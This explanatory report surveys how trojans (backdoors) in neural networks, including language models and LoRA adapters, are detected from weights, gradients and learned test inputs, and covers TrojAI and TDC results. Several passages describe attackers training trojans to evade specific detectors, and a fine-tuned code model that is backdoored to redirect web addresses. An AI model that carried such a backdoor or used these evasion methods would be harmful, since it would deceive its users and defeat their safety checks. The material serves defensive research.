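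When researchers built trojans to evade their own detectors, the results were mixed. Shen and colleagues trained models to hide the raised scores that K-Arm uses to discard candidates. Detection dropped from 100% to 40%, but the models' accuracy also dropped, from 80.0% to 65.5%. A similar attempt against FeatureRE reduced its detection accuracy to 65% and lowered the trojaned network's accuracy on clean inputs by seven points. The drops in model accuracy would give a buyer some warning. GRASP, which Reese and colleagues also describe, reshapes a trojan so that gradient search is less likely to find its trigger, without making the trojan less effective.

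## Detecting a trojan from the network's weights and gradients

Weight analysis searches a network's parameters for signs of a trojan, without running the network on any input. It avoids trigger inversion's long searches and assumptions about the trigger. Reese and colleagues found it fast and often accurate on small models, but much weaker on large ones.

### Turning models into features

A weight detector is a classifier whose training examples are whole networks. Its developers collect networks labelled clean or trojaned and reduce each one to a list of numbers, called features. They then train a classifier, such as a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), to distinguish clean networks from trojaned ones by their features. To check a new network, the detector computes the same features, and the classifier estimates the probability that the network has a trojan.

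The International Computer Science Institute's TrojAI team started with simple statistics for each layer, such as the lowest, highest and average weight. They added kurtosis, which is high when a few weights lie far from the rest, and norms, which measure the overall size of a table of weights. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. They also used singular values, which measure how much a table of weights stretches its input in different directions, from most to least. A trojan that adds one strong new route through a layer may raise the largest singular value relative to the others.

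These features gave a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in the first two malware rounds but 0.72 in the third. The program scanned all the models in the first malware round in about ten minutes. In the object-detection round of February 2023, it took 34 hours, mostly because the team computed so many features and singular values, and its ROC-AUC was only 0.75.

It is hard to say why such features work. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the norms of clean and trojaned models from the September 2022 image round overlapped so much that the average norm separated them no better than chance. One might have expected trojaned models to have larger norms, since they must react strongly to a small trigger. A random forest given the norm of each layer's weights separately classified about 64% of unseen models correctly, so the norms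 do contain information about the trojan, but not as a simple increase in size.

### Networks that differ only in order

A classifier could also use the weights themselves as features. This runs into a difficulty, because two networks can do exactly the same thing with their weights in a different order. Take a network with one input x and two hidden units:

output = 3·max(0, 2x) + 5·max(0, −x)

Swapping the units changes nothing for any x:

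output = 5·max(0, −x) + 3·max(0, 2x)

Swapping a network's two hidden units changes the order of its weights but not its output. One network's file might list the weights (2, −1) for the first layer and (3, 5) for the second, while the file for an identical network lists (−1, 2) and (5, 3). A classifier that used the first weight as a feature would get 2 from one file and −1 from the other, even though the networks are the same. A layer with 100 hidden units can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways, and training from random weights is equally likely to produce any of them.

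Huster and colleagues deal with this by sorting the weights within each layer. Both networks above then give (−1, 2) and (3, 5), but sorting discards the information about how the weights are connected. The network 5·max(0, 2x) + 3·max(0, −x) produces the same sorted lists, yet at x = 1 it outputs 10 and the other two output 6.

Averages, norms and singular values don't depend on the order either. SRI International's team designed detector networks whose output cannot depend on it. A function of three inputs with terms up to the second degree normally has 13 coefficients to learn, but only four if it must give the same result for every order of the inputs. With fewer coefficients to learn, a detector can learn its own features from raw weights. On the PDF malware classifiers, such a detector reached a ROC-AUC of 0.80, against 0.67 for a similar one that used fixed histograms of the weights.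 The team could not extend the test to larger models because ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights needed more than 24 gigabytes of graphics memory.

### A linear classifier on the weights

Huster and colleagues asked whether a weighted sum of a network's parameters is enough to separate clean models from trojaned ones. Their four-step method requires all the models to share one architecture.

1. Subtract the weights of the reference model, if the models have one in common.
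2. Divide each tensor (a table of weights or biases) by its standard deviation.
3. Keep the 25 tensors that best separate clean from trojaned models on their own, and from these the 1,000 best single weights.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of those 1,000 values into a probability.

Subtracting the reference model's weights helps only because each tensor is then divided by its standard deviation. Subtraction alone shifts every model by the same amount, and the boundary between clean and trojaned models can shift with them. Before subtraction, a tensor's standard deviation mostly reflects the reference model's own weights. Afterwards it measures how far fine-tuning moved the weights, so dividing by it removes the overall size of the changes but keeps their pattern. Without the reference model, the ROC-AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 in one object-detection round and from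 0.97 to 0.90 in a question-answering round.

The same method did well in five of the six rounds below without redesign. The weight statistics column shows the International Computer Science Institute's results, and the last column shows the best competing entry on the leaderboard.

| Round | Linear method | Weight statistics | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, August 2022 | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
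| Images, September 2022 | 0.99 | – | 0.96 |
| Objects, February 2023 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Lava maze, July 2023 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Answering questions, 2023 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Randomised lava maze, August 2023 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The linear method failed in the February 2023 round, where the test models had different triggers from the training models and came from a different distribution. Its ROC-AUC of 0.52 was close to guessing, and its cross-entropy of 1.14 was worse than guessing, so it must have been confidently wrong about many models. The best competitor in that round was ODSCAN, which searches for the trigger.

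Sorting had a large effect, but sometimes made the results worse. The table gives ROC-AUCs for networks trained from random weights, from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, and for fine-tuned networks, from TrojAI's September 2022 round.

| Networks | Starting point | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
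| Small photographs, 100 classes | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| German traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI, MobileNet | Published model | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI, ResNet | Published model | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI, vision transformer | Published model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

This pattern makes sense because models fine-tuned from one source keep its order of units, so sorting discards information about how the units connect and gains nothing. But the pattern has exceptions. On the leaderboard for the September 2022 round, the sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99. TrojAI's lava agents also started from random weights, yet the method reached 1.00 on the first maze without sorting. A user who doesn't know how a model was made may benefit from trying both versions.

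The challenge's organisers had trained their trojaned networks to resemble clean ones, so the sorted scores also show that a moderate effort to hide a trojan may still leave trojaned and clean networks separable by their weights. However, the classifier had learned from trojans that the same organisers had hidden in the same way.

Huster and colleagues say about 50 training models are needed per architecture. With only a handful, too many weights separate the clean models from the trojaned ones by chance. With five of each, a weight unrelated to the trojan has a 2/252 (0.8%) probability of separating the two groups perfectly. Among ten million such weights, about 79,000 would do so, and the method keeps only 1,000 weights. With 25 models of each kind, practically no weights would separate the groups by chance. An earlier text round had only about 23 training models per combination of task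 and architecture, and many of the classifiers did poorly. When the researchers added NIST's released test models to the training set, the average ROC-AUC was 0.77.

### The final-layer test

A buyer with no labelled models at all can still make one check on a classifier's last layer. In this layer, each class has a row of weights, and the network computes the score for a class by multiplying its row by the features that the earlier layers have found. Suppose the rows for six classes have these sums:

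3.1, 2.9, 3.4, 3.0, 3.2, 7.6

Dixon's Q test, an old statistical test for one outlier in a small sample, divides the gap between the largest value and its neighbour by the whole range:

Q = (7.6 − 3.4)/(7.6 − 2.9) = 4.2/4.7 = 0.89

For six values, the 95% critical value is 0.625. The last class is therefore an outlier, and the test marks it as a trojan's likely target.

Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, explain the large row by how training works. For each example, training changes the row wᵢ of class i by

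η(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)z

Here η is the step size, yᵢ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, ŷᵢ is the probability the network gave to class i, and z is the list of features. In most networks no feature is negative, so training on a photograph of a stop sign increases the "stop" row and decreases all the others. But if poisoned photographs of every kind of sign are labelled "speed limit", the "speed limit" row also gains from the features of all those other signs. No other row gains in this way, so the sum of the "speed limit" row ends up unusually high.

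The explanation applies only when the trigger works on every class and there is a single target class. A trojan that affects only stop signs adds the features of only one other class to the target's row, so that row should stand out less. If every class is a target, any one row may not stand out at all.

Fields and colleagues tried the test on 174 trojaned and 502 clean models from TrojAI. For polygon triggers, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the trojaned models and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. But they chose that threshold by looking at labelled models, and the standard threshold for eight classes is higher, at 0.468 even for 90% confidence. For photo-filter triggers, the paper's text gives a miss rate of 2% with 9% false alarms, but its table of thresholds lists a miss rate of 16.3% at the same rate of false alarms.

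The mark also appeared in face and speech networks that attackers had downloaded and retrained. In an age-recognition network, the attack raised the target's row as expected, but the test missed the trojan because that row had been abnormally small before the attack.

An attacker who knows the test can train the target's row to have an ordinary average. When Fields and colleagues did this on traffic signs, clean accuracy dropped from 97.6% to 95.8% and the attack success rate from 99.1% to 98.3%. They argue that the lower accuracy could reveal the attack, but few buyers would notice a loss of 1.8 points. Many weights in the row had also moved to the same small negative value, which is another trace of the attack.

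Later work found that the row sum alone is too simple a measure. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, examined seven trojaned networks and found that some had no unusually high average in the target's row. One had raised the target's bias instead, and others had changed only the upper or lower end of the row's weights. The reason is that a trigger changes the features by some amount δ, and the target t must then beat every other class j. The part of its lead that comes from the trigger is

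(wₜ − wⱼ)·δ + (bₜ − bⱼ)

Training can increase this by aligning the weights wₜ with δ or by raising the bias bₜ. Yu and colleagues therefore combine several measures of the last layer and compare them with the scores of clean models. Their scanner, DFBScanner, detected 97.17% of more than 5,000 trojaned image classifiers, with a false-positive rate of 0.95%, in about a thousandth of a second per model. The models covered 12 architectures and 20 kinds of trigger, and some had every class as a target. This is much stronger evidence than there was for the original test, but it covers only image classifiers.

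### Learned test inputs

Some detectors run the suspect network on a few artificial inputs and check its outputs for signs of a trojan. The inputs need not contain the trigger or be recognisable. Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, trained between 1,000 and 2,000 networks for each task and architecture, half of them trojaned. They then learned up to ten test images together with a classifier that judges whether a network is trojaned from its scores for all classes. At each step, they ran the images through the training networks and adjusted both the images and the classifier to reduce the classifier's errors. They suggest that the images become collages of many possible triggers, which a trojaned network is likely to react to.

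With ten learned images, the ROC-AUC was 1.00 for digits and small photographs, 0.90 or 0.96 for traffic signs depending on the architecture, and 0.92 for a task with larger photographs. The test networks had triggers that the detector had not been trained on. Images of random noise scored between 0.54 and 0.59 on everything except digits, so learning the images was essential. Checking one traffic sign network took about 20 milliseconds, compared with half an hour for a version of Neural Cleanse. The learned images also worked on other architectures, though somewhat less well. Images trained on triggers of 7 by 7 pixels had a ROC-AUC of 0.83 on triggers of 5 by 5.

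In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) address the shortage of labelled models by having the defender train them. Their method, MNTD, trains 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned "shadow" networks on a small clean dataset. Each trojaned network gets a random target and a trigger with a random shape, position, pattern and transparency. MNTD then learns ten test inputs and a classifier, much as Kolouri and colleagues' method does. The defender needs only the suspect network's outputs, so the method also works on a model available only through an online service.

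The average ROC-AUC was 0.97 across tasks with images, speech, electricity records and film reviews, and the lowest was 0.89, for film reviews. The shadow networks could be much less accurate than the networks under test. On small photographs, their clean accuracy was 39%, compared with 61% for the networks under test. A variant trained only on clean shadow networks was unreliable, with scores ranging from 0.9998 down to no better than guessing, so the detector needs examples of trojans. Training 4,096 networks is practical for small classifiers but hardly so for large language models.

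Attackers can train trojaned networks to evade a detector that uses a fixed set of test inputs. Kolouri and colleagues found that someone with full access to the test inputs and the detector's classifier could do this. To prevent it, Xu and colleagues chose part of their detector at random each time they ran it, then tuned the rest, so an attacker couldn't prepare for the exact version. Against attackers who knew everything except that version, the detector kept a ROC-AUC of about 0.90.

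### Using gradients

A gradient measures how much a network's output or error changes when one number changes slightly. SRI's team fed a network inputs with a possible trigger, computed the gradients for all the weights, and gave histograms of them to one of its order-independent detectors. This raised the ROC-AUC from 0.68 to 0.90 on the September 2022 images and from 0.67 to 0.91 on PDF malware, but the method scored 0.51 on the February 2023 objects. According to Reese and colleagues, the inputs may have failed to activate the trojans, or the triggers in that round may have been too varied to produce a consistent pattern in the gradients. Counting how often the models confused one class of object with another worked better in that round, scoring 0.76.

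For reinforcement-learning agents, a detector can take gradients with respect to the input instead of the weights. In the lava mazes, the gradient of an agent's chosen action shows how strongly each number in the agent's view affects the choice. A clean agent's move should depend mainly on the goal and on lava in its way, but a trojaned agent must also respond to the trigger, which can produce an unusual pattern of influence. SRI got its perfect scores on the two lava mazes by measuring such influences, while the linear method reached only 0.89 on the randomised one. All these agents did one simple task, so the scores are weak evidence of how well either method works on agents in general.

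### Larger models, and the question of proof

Reese and colleagues found that detection from weight statistics became less accurate as models grew, with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. They think this is because a large network doing a simple task has many spare weights, so a trojan can consist of many tiny changes, while a trojan in a small network requires fewer, larger ones. Huster and colleagues saw something similar in question answering, where their detector did better on two simpler language models than on a more complex one.

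This evidence doesn't separate the effect of model size from other factors. A larger model also yields more features, and a classifier with more features needs more training examples. The architectures differed too, and trojans may be easier to detect in some than in others. Weight detectors transfer poorly between architectures, so a new architecture may require a new collection of labelled models.

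Even a correct result from weight analysis is hard to act on, because it is a probability that a vendor can dispute. If trigger inversion recovers a working trigger, such as a sticker, anyone can paste it on a photograph and see the model's answer change. Reese and colleagues therefore suggest using weight analysis to screen many models quickly and trigger inversion to confirm suspected trojans.

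### Adapters and fine-tuned language models

Since TrojAI's rounds ended, much of the work on weight analysis has moved to adapters for language models. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves each table of weights W in a published model fixed and adds a small correction:

W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, then B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Together, B and A hold 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. People share hundreds of thousands of adapters on Hugging Face. Adapters suit weight analysis well because each one is already the difference from a known reference model, and the fixed base keeps the units in the same order.

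*PEFTGuard* (2024) presented an early classifier that learns directly from adapter weights. It correctly classified 98% to 100% of adapters for Llama-2-7B. Weight analysis can therefore work on a model with seven billion parameters when labelled adapters for the same model are available.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) uses only 20 features, five statistics on the correction to each of four tables in one layer. One statistic is the largest singular value divided by their sum, which is 0.4 for singular values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and 0.7 for 7, 1, 1 and 1. A trojan that links one trigger to one response tends to concentrate the correction, which raises this share. The detector made no errors on 100 test adapters for each of three model families.

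The detectors got these perfect scores under favourable conditions. The researchers calibrated a separate detector for each family with 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters, and the test adapters had the same two kinds of trigger as the calibration set. The most useful statistic also differed from family to family. The researchers did not test the detectors against an attacker who tries to spread the correction more evenly.

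*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports less favourable results for trojans planted in adapters that turn a language model into a filter for malicious prompts. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the variation in norm between the parts of an adapter perfectly separated clean adapters from trojaned ones. On a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family, this statistic had a ROC-AUC of only 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. In the larger model, the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the poison did. On a small Llama model, the statistic scored 0.56, while the average norm separated the adapters perfectly. Even on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a threshold set for adapters of rank 16 missed every trojaned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32.

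The comparison between model sizes is limited because Lelle had only four clean adapters for the larger model, and most of the trojaned adapters for that model had learned from 15 poisoned examples or fewer. Still, the changes of statistic and threshold show how much such a detector depends on its calibration. A detector that ran the adapters on trial phrases worked on both other models without adjustment, though it worked less well when none of the phrases shared words with the trigger.

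Another approach tries to work out from the weights what the trojan does. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small model, to write code that contacts a different web address when given a secret phrase. A script compares the fine-tuned weights with the original ones and produces a page listing the words that the change affects most. One such page shows that fine-tuning made "invalid" more likely where the model is about to write "test", the ending of every proper address in its tasks. None of 22 clean fine-tuned models showed this change. A large language model then reads the page, along with a description of the fine-tuning's purpose, and judges whether the fine-tuned model does anything else that matters for security.

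The reader flagged 40 of 47 trojaned models and 7 of 320 clean ones, without any trojaned models to learn from. It correctly described the change of address in all 40 cases. These descriptions partly supply the missing proof, since they identify the target behaviour but not the trigger. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the change, the reader flagged none of the 47. But the reader found only 6 of 15 trojans that added a web request and none of 12 that altered a single character of the address. A simple script with fixed rules did almost as well on the main test, and the difference was not statistically significant.

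On LoRA adapters the method found none of 48 trojans. This is compatible with the high scores of other adapter scanners, which had learned from labelled trojaned adapters. Bulut also ran the original and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks, which could be chosen without knowing the trigger, and gave the same reader a page listing the words that had become more likely after fine-tuning. With that page, the reader flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 adapters.

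## False alarms and missed trojans

Bulut's reader wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or about 2%. How much trouble this false-alarm rate causes depends on how many of the scanned models contain trojans.

Suppose a company scans 10,000 downloaded models, 10 of them trojaned, with a detector that finds 90% of trojaned models and flags 5% of clean ones. The scan produces 9 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so only about one flagged model in 57 has a trojan. In TrojAI, half the models were trojaned. With that proportion, the same detector would produce 4,500 true alarms and 250 false ones from 10,000 models, and about 95% of its alarms would be correct.

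The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the company's alarms to be true. The test sets of TrojAI's first 12 rounds had at most 252 clean models each, far too few to measure such a low rate.

Running a second, equally good detector on the 509 flagged models would leave about 8 true alarms and 25 false ones if the two detectors' errors were independent. They often aren't, because some clean networks respond to patterns that behave like triggers.

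### Triggers that nobody planted

If someone replaces 80% of a photograph with a picture of a junco (a small bird), a classifier will very probably answer "junco", and nobody would call that a trojan. Sometimes a much smaller piece is enough. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean, publicly available classifier that mistook 78% of hummingbird pictures for juncos when a 25-by-25-pixel patch was in the corner. The patch, generated by a search, showed something like a junco's eye and beak.

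According to Liu and colleagues, up to 40% of the 552 clean training models in TrojAI's second round had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. In one clean model, two of the invented traffic signs were blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. ABS found a patch resembling that symbol, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse flagged the model as trojaned.

A scanner can avoid many of these false alarms by accepting only very small triggers, but it then misses large planted ones. The planted polygons in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let ABS search for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. False alarms are also more likely when the scanner has few clean images. In the fourth round NIST supplied 2 to 5 images per class instead of 10 to 20, and when there are only two or three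 images, a meaningless patch can easily fool a network on every one.

### How common and how strong they are

To look for natural trojans, TrojAI's evaluators took each team's best detector, provided it was good enough, and listed the clean models that at least half of these detectors wrongly flagged as trojaned. Over the first 12 rounds, this produced 126 candidates among 1,730 clean test models, or 7%. The share per round ranged from 1% to 14%.

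Only 2 of the second round's 72 clean models were candidates, although Liu and colleagues report 40% for its training models. The two figures measure different things. A search could find natural triggers in many models, but the round's leading detector already filtered most of them out. A candidate doesn't necessarily have a natural trigger either, since detectors may fail on it for another reason.

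The evaluators then compared the candidates' training settings with those of 10,000 randomly drawn groups of clean models. In the fourth and fifth rounds, candidates tended to have had stronger adversarial training, even though NIST had introduced it to suppress natural triggers. In the fifth round, half the candidates were trained on the same dataset of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 in use. Neither pattern held in every round, and Reese and colleagues do not claim that the settings caused the errors.

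To measure the strength of natural triggers, the evaluators attacked the models of the September 2022 image round with patches computed for each model. The smallest patches on the signs covered 5% to 15% of the sign, as did the polygons planted in that round. Each attack started from a randomly chosen class, and the evaluators made five attempts per model.

Some patches in trojaned models worked on more than 80% of images. Where the starting class had a planted trigger, 73% of these strong patches made the model classify images as the attacker's target class, and most looked similar to the original polygon. After the evaluators excluded patches that shared a class with a planted trigger, no small patch on a sign worked on more than 80% of images, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. With those patches excluded, clean and trojaned models were about equally vulnerable. The content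 of the patch mattered, since small patches showing random noise or an unfamiliar sign almost always worked on less than 10% of images.

Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack and that natural ones did not distort the programme's scores. The evidence supports this for the round they tested, but that round had only one candidate among 108 clean models, so it can't explain the false alarms in rounds where the share was 14%. Five attempts from random classes may also miss a model's weakest pair of classes, which a thorough scanner would find.

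There are no comparable figures for language models. Reese and colleagues describe how a model might learn a harmful response to some ordinary phrasing in its training text. Their experiments measured how strongly models with planted triggers attend to the trigger words, not how often natural trojans occur.

### Ex-Ray

Ex-Ray is a check that runs after a scanner has found a trigger that makes a network classify pictures of a victim class V as a target class T. If the trigger works by adding the features that normally distinguish T from V, like the junco's beak, Ex-Ray treats it as natural.

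Like FeatureRE, Ex-Ray splits the network in two, here at a late layer, with g producing the features and h the answer. It then takes pictures v of class V and t of class T, and searches for the smallest mask M that satisfies

h((1 − M)·g(v) + M·g(t)) = T and h((1 − M)·g(t) + M·g(v)) = V

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for every feature, where 1 swaps the feature completely between the two pictures and 0 leaves it unchanged. The search starts by swapping every feature, which necessarily exchanges the two answers, and then reduces the mask for as long as the swap still exchanges them.

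This gives a first mask, M₁, of the features that normally separate the classes. Ex-Ray computes a second mask, M₂, in the same way from pictures of V with and without the trigger. The overlap is

Σ min(M₁, M₂) / min(ΣM₁, ΣM₂)

Suppose a layer has five features and M₁ = (0, 0.9, 0, 1, 0.2). If the trigger's mask is (0, 1, 0, 0.8, 0), the overlap is 1.7/1.8, or 94%, and the trigger is natural. If the mask is (1, 0, 0.8, 0.1, 0), the overlap is 0.1/1.9, or 5%, so the trigger relies on features that have little to do with the difference between the classes. Because the search can return different masks for the same features, Ex-Ray also swaps the two masks. If more than 80% of the answers still change as intended, it treats the trigger as natural too.

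Swapping in both directions matters because a trigger can work by hiding V's features instead of adding T's. In one clean model, masks computed in a single direction shared only one entry, although the trigger was natural, while masks computed in both directions shared many.

Liu and colleagues added Ex-Ray to ABS and ran both on TrojAI's training models. They let ABS search for fairly large triggers, which produced many false alarms for Ex-Ray to remove.

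| Models | False alarms, ABS alone | False alarms with Ex-Ray | Trojaned models found, ABS alone | Trojaned models found with Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons | 218 of 552 | 19 | 254 of 276 | 198 |
| Round 2, filters | 293 of 552 | 32 | 260 of 276 | 204 |
| Round 3, polygons | 208 of 504 | 46 | 235 of 252 | 200 |
| Round 3, filters | 334 of 504 | 39 | 213 of 252 | 149 |
| Round 4, polygons | 355 of 504 | 53 | 137 of 143 | 105 |
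| Round 4, filters | 376 of 504 | 46 | 331 of 361 | 242 |

Ex-Ray removed between 78% and 91% of the false alarms in these rounds, but also up to 30% of the correct detections. On NIST's hidden test models, with tuned settings, it raised the ROC-AUC from 0.74 to 0.89 in the second round and from 0.55 to 0.90 in the fourth. At the second-round rates for polygon triggers, the company with 10,000 models would get 9 true alarms and about 3,900 false ones with ABS alone, and 7 true alarms and about 340 false ones with Ex-Ray. Even with Ex-Ray, it would still have to investigate about 50 models for each trojan it found.

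How much Ex-Ray helps depends on the scanner. On the second round, it cut Neural Cleanse's false alarms from 332 to 73, but also reduced its correct detections from 180 to 127. A detector from SRI, trained on labelled models, made only 17 false alarms on 158 clean models. Ex-Ray reduced these to 9 and lost one of 120 correct detections.

Ex-Ray wrongly clears a trojaned model when the trigger resembles the target class. In one case, the two classes differed mainly in having a red or a white border, and the trigger was a red polygon. Ex-Ray wrongly flags a clean model when two classes are so alike that almost any disturbance makes the model mistake one for the other, because the disturbance then needn't resemble either class. An attacker can also try to evade Ex-Ray by training a network so that triggered images produce the same internal activity as the target class. At the strongest useful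 setting of this attack, Ex-Ray still caught the one trojaned model but also flagged 65% of the clean ones. The trojaned model's accuracy fell to 82%, compared with 89% at the weakest setting.

### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

Searching a language model for trojans can turn up many inputs that produce the attacker's target text without finding the trigger the attacker chose. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* describes a contest in which entrants received a language model with thousands of planted trojans, along with the target texts, and had to find the triggers. One entrant's *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge* explains that entrants had to identify the exact triggers used in training, not just any string that produced the right text.

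The contest therefore had two scores. One was the share of submitted strings that made the model produce the target text. The other, recall, measured how closely the submitted strings resembled the planted triggers by counting shared word sequences. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for several search methods.

| Method | Strings that worked | Recall |
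|---|---|---|
| Random sentences of the same kind as the triggers | – | 0.14 |
| PEZ | 5.2% | 0.105 |
| GBDA | 5.6% | 0.116 |
| UAT | 3.0% | 0.131 |
| GCG, best run | 98.7% | 0.167 |

The contest used PEZ, GBDA and UAT as baselines. GCG, which uses gradients to choose replacement words, found working strings almost every time, but its recall was only 0.027 higher than that of random sentences, which scored 0.14 through accidental matches.

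Either the planted trojans respond to many strings besides their own triggers, or a determined search can make a language model produce almost any short text. The scores are consistent with both explanations, and if the second is correct, a working string is hardly any evidence of a trojan. In both cases the defender still doesn't know the real trigger, so a filter that blocks the recovered string would let it through.

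*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), written by participants, questions whether anyone can recover planted triggers from the target texts alone. A buyer would not even have the target texts, which would make the task harder. The 2026 work suggests that the gap between the two scores may grow with model size, but has not tested this. The image results were more encouraging, since the strong patches in trojaned models often resembled the planted polygons. But a patch with a few adjustable properties has far fewer possible alternatives than a string of arbitrary words.

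### Is a natural trojan a detection error?

Liu and colleagues count it as a false alarm when a scanner flags a clean model because of a natural trigger. They argue that natural triggers are unavoidable when two classes look alike, so neither the model nor its maker is at fault, and that a trojan scanner should give as few false warnings as a virus scanner. Natural and planted triggers may also need different repairs. In a small experiment with five clean and five trojaned models, the researchers trained the networks to ignore the triggers that a scanner had found. The smallest working trigger grew to about five times its original size in the trojaned models but only 2.3 times in the clean ones, which also lost more accuracy.

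The argument against calling it an error is that an attacker can exploit a weakness regardless of how it got there. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier for aerial photographs that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. A military base could build a pitch to pass as a school, without anyone having tampered with the model. The evaluators also trained a classifier on satellite images and found that its error rate for military facilities was significantly different in pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning. They had tried many time windows and reported the most extreme, so the result for that hour may mean little, but the approach could reveal weaknesses that a search for patches would not find.

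Whether a natural trigger counts as a false alarm depends on what the buyer has to decide. It does count as one if the buyer is about to accuse a vendor of sabotage and needs to know whether anybody tampered with the model. But a buyer about to install the model in a car needs to know whether a small sticker can fool it 78% of the time, whatever the cause. In that case a natural trigger may be even more dangerous than a planted one, because anyone with access to the network can compute it, as with a universal adversarial perturbation, while at first only the attacker knows a planted trigger.

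Counting natural triggers as successful detections would turn some of the company's 500 false alarms into useful warnings. But the company still would not know what to do next, because another vendor's model for the same classes may well have the same weakness. TrojAI's detectors returned a single probability. A scanner would be more useful if it reported the trigger it found, how often the trigger works and whether it resembles the target class. Liu and colleagues propose that publishers state how similar a model's classes are, so that users know where to expect natural triggers.

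### Trojans that work only some of the time

TrojAI's entry rules excluded trojans with low attack success rates, but these can still be useful to an attacker who tries repeatedly. A trigger that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of working at least once in ten independent attempts. Such a trojan may also need fewer poisoned examples and could leave fainter traces in the model.

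Detectors built for strong trojans worked almost as well on weak ones. In the question-answering round of August 2023, NIST kept a trojaned model only if its answers to triggered questions scored above 0.75 for agreement with the attacker's target. Most of the models it trained but excluded scored between 0.1 and 0.4. When the evaluators ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on these excluded models, the median loss in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05.

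The result for large language models was different. Four teams' detectors had scored a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 in the April 2024 round. On a set of 12 models whose triggers all fell short of the required 95%, the results varied greatly, and the worst ROC-AUC was about the level of guessing. The size of the drop is uncertain with so few models, but the drop is still a reason to distrust the perfect scores, which came from an equally small test set.

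### Spare capacity

If spare capacity makes trojans in large networks harder to detect, it would help to know how much of its capacity a network uses. NIST's researchers tried to measure this by recording each neuron as on or off and counting which states of a layer occurred for each class. A layer with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible states. For a layer with eight neurons and two classes, an even division gives each class 128 states, or 7 bits. A class that uses only 16 states, all equally often, uses 4 bits and leaves 3 unused. A trojan that brings 16 more states into use would leave 2 bits unused.

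In simulations with six layers of eight neurons, simple trojans changed this measure by at least 0.45 bits for one class and 0.70 bits for the other. Retraining a network from a different starting point changed it by about 0.46 bits, so the 0.45-bit change was no larger than the noise. A trojan spread over four regions of a complicated pattern changed the measure by as little as 0.03 bits and would have gone unnoticed.

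Real networks have far more spare capacity. Reese and colleagues calculated that one layer of an image classifier from the fourth round had enough available states for more than two trillion classes of traffic sign. Some levels of use appeared in three trojaned models but not in the clean model compared with them. Four models are too few to test a detector, and the researchers report no detection rates for different amounts of spare capacity. It is plausible that spare capacity hides trojans, but these experiments mainly show how that capacity might be measured.

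### Overfitted detectors, and combining them

A detector can also miss trojans because its developers fitted it too closely to the models they had. TrojAI's detectors often did poorly outside their own round, and the problem also appeared within the fourth round. After a weak first entry, the Perspecta team submitted three detectors that did very well on the training models and badly on the test and holdout models. The team's next detector did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets, and it met the round's target. A team without hidden test models might have kept one of the three overfitted detectors.

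Combining detectors should help if they fail on different models. If three detectors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80% of the time.

The evaluators combined the better detectors from each of the first nine rounds, using both a weighted sum and a support vector machine, a more flexible kind of classifier. They fitted each to the test models and scored it on the holdout models. A second study used random forests in two of the rounds. The table gives cross-entropy on the holdout models, where lower is better and guessing scores 0.693.

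| Round | Best single detector | Weighted sum | Support vector machine | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 | – |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 | – |
| 3 | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 | 0.148 |
| 4 | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 | – |
| 5 | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.179 | – |
| 6 | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.203 |
| 7 | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 | – |
| 8 | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.701 | – |
| 9 | 0.391 | 0.487 | 0.605 | – |

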